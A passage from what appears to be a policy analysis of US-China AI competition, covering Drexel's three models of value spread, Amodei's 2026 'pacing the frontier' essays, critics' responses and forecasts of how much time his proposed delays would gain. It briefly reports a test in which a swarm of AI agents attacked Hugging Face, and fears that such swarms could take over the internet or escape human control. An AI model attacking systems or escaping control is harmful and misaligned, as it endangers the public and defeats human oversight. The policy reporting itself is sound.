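Some supporters of competition with China also doubted that one side could win outright. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute agreed that China's system was dangerous but thought Washington had misunderstood how values spread. His *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (June 2026) described three ways the rivalry might shape the morals of AI.

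| Model | How values spread | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Breakaway dominance | The leader in technology gains power, and its values follow | Build faster than China |
| Encoded values | Developers build values into products that other countries adopt | Decide what democratic AI should do, then export it |
| Emergent control regimes | Rivals slowly agree on rules for the most dangerous uses | Shape the rules early, while pursuing national advantage |

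The idea of breakaway dominance connects the race claim to the stakes claim, and Drexel thought it took up too much of Washington's attention. He noted that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb had lasted only four years and that Chinese AI companies were only months behind. He also argued that a country's values do not automatically spread with its inventions, citing the internet, which American engineers built on libertarian principles and China turned into a tool of censorship.

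The encoded-values model depends only on the stakes claim. China requires advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and a cheap Chinese model might spread those values abroad even if an American one is better. This argument is more specific than the commission's argument about platforms, and researchers can test it by asking the models questions. It is less clear that a chatbot that avoids discussing Tiananmen Square will make a country such as Brazil less democratic. Users can also retrain a model that its developer has released for download.

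Drexel criticized the United States just as severely. He wrote that American AI might do more to erode democratic values than to support them, because of deepfakes and targeted political manipulation, and that American firms had helped build China's system of control. He thought the United States still had no clear account of the values it was competing for, five years after the first commission had called AI a values competition. He proposed a presidential council or a congressional commission on democratic AI.

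Part of his case against breakaway dominance soon became outdated. He wrote that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubted that AI would soon improve itself at great speed. By September, Amodei was describing that process as under way at Anthropic and across the industry. Faster progress doesn't mean that one country will pull decisively ahead of the others, but it makes a lead of a few months more valuable.

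### Amodei's essays of 2026

At the start of 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei opposed selling advanced chips to China because China was several years behind in making them and the next few years would be critical. He also wanted laws to protect civil liberties in democracies, with "guardrails for everyone". Like the commission in its chapter on civil liberties, he thought AI could strengthen any state that used it.

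In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In late July, he called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The next day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down.

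Amodei (2026) took up their cause in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for going more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

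His plan had three steps, which did not have to come strictly in order:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify them.

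The second step is the coalition claim, but democracies would now act together to slow themselves down. The entente strategy wanted the coalition to move faster than its rivals.

Amodei said that any slowdown by American companies was "limited by the lead" they had over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed by more, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies by military force.

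Shultz objected that Amodei had no evidence that Chinese developers cared less about control, and that American companies were doing little to prevent the problem themselves. Bauschard accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the rest of the argument incomplete. He argued that better models do not produce drones without factories, minerals and trained crews. He also noted that Amodei warned that AI might escape human control, but then treated Chinese AI as a weapon that the Chinese state would control. Amodei had allowed for both outcomes, but he gave little reason to expect military domination if China kept control of its AI.

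### The lead as an argument for speed or delay

The same democratic lead now supports opposite policies.

| Text | Claims it needs | Use of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | All four | Speed, with time for safety near the end |
| Altman, July 2024 | All four | Speed |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | All four | Speed, then a bargain with rivals |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 | Race | Competition short of a monopoly |
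| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Race and coalition, with some stakes | Delay, up to the size of the lead |

Amodei limits the time American companies can spend on safety to the length of their lead over China. If they are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. Slowing China down lengthens the lead, which is why his plan for restraint also includes getting the US government to deny China chips and chip-making machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backed three bills for this purpose.

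By his own figures, the American lead is usually shorter than the extra time he thought was needed. In September he thought "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from November in which he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if the companies used their whole lead, they might need chip controls to delay China by up to another 18 months. Abiri gives reason to doubt that leads last, reporting that the measured gap between the best American and Chinese systems once fell from nine per cent to two in 13 months.

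Chinese critics attacked the combination of restraint and containment. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Holding China back would allow more time for restraint, but it makes diplomacy harder because the third step requires an agreement with the government that the chip controls are meant to weaken.

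Reactions in the West differed too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. Amodei had promised that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is particularly attractive to a company in the lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with President Trump, who had said that whoever wins AI, wins, and argued that the danger of a Chinese lead was a reason not to slow down at all.

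*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off training its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, and six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. In the accompanying essay, Amodei called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic would try 14 days as an experiment.

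The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimates, with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies keep applying them as AI speeds up.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
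| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

The six-week delay gains little because Anthropic's other research continues. On these estimates, even the longest waiting period loses less time than a lead of 6 to 12 months provides, so Amodei could defend his whole programme to someone who mainly feared China.

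Lifland thought this was far too little. He believed that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the United States' lead was much shorter than that. He wanted American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they were serious, followed by negotiations for a slowdown in both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he wanted the companies to resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which is close to the limit Amodei had set in September.
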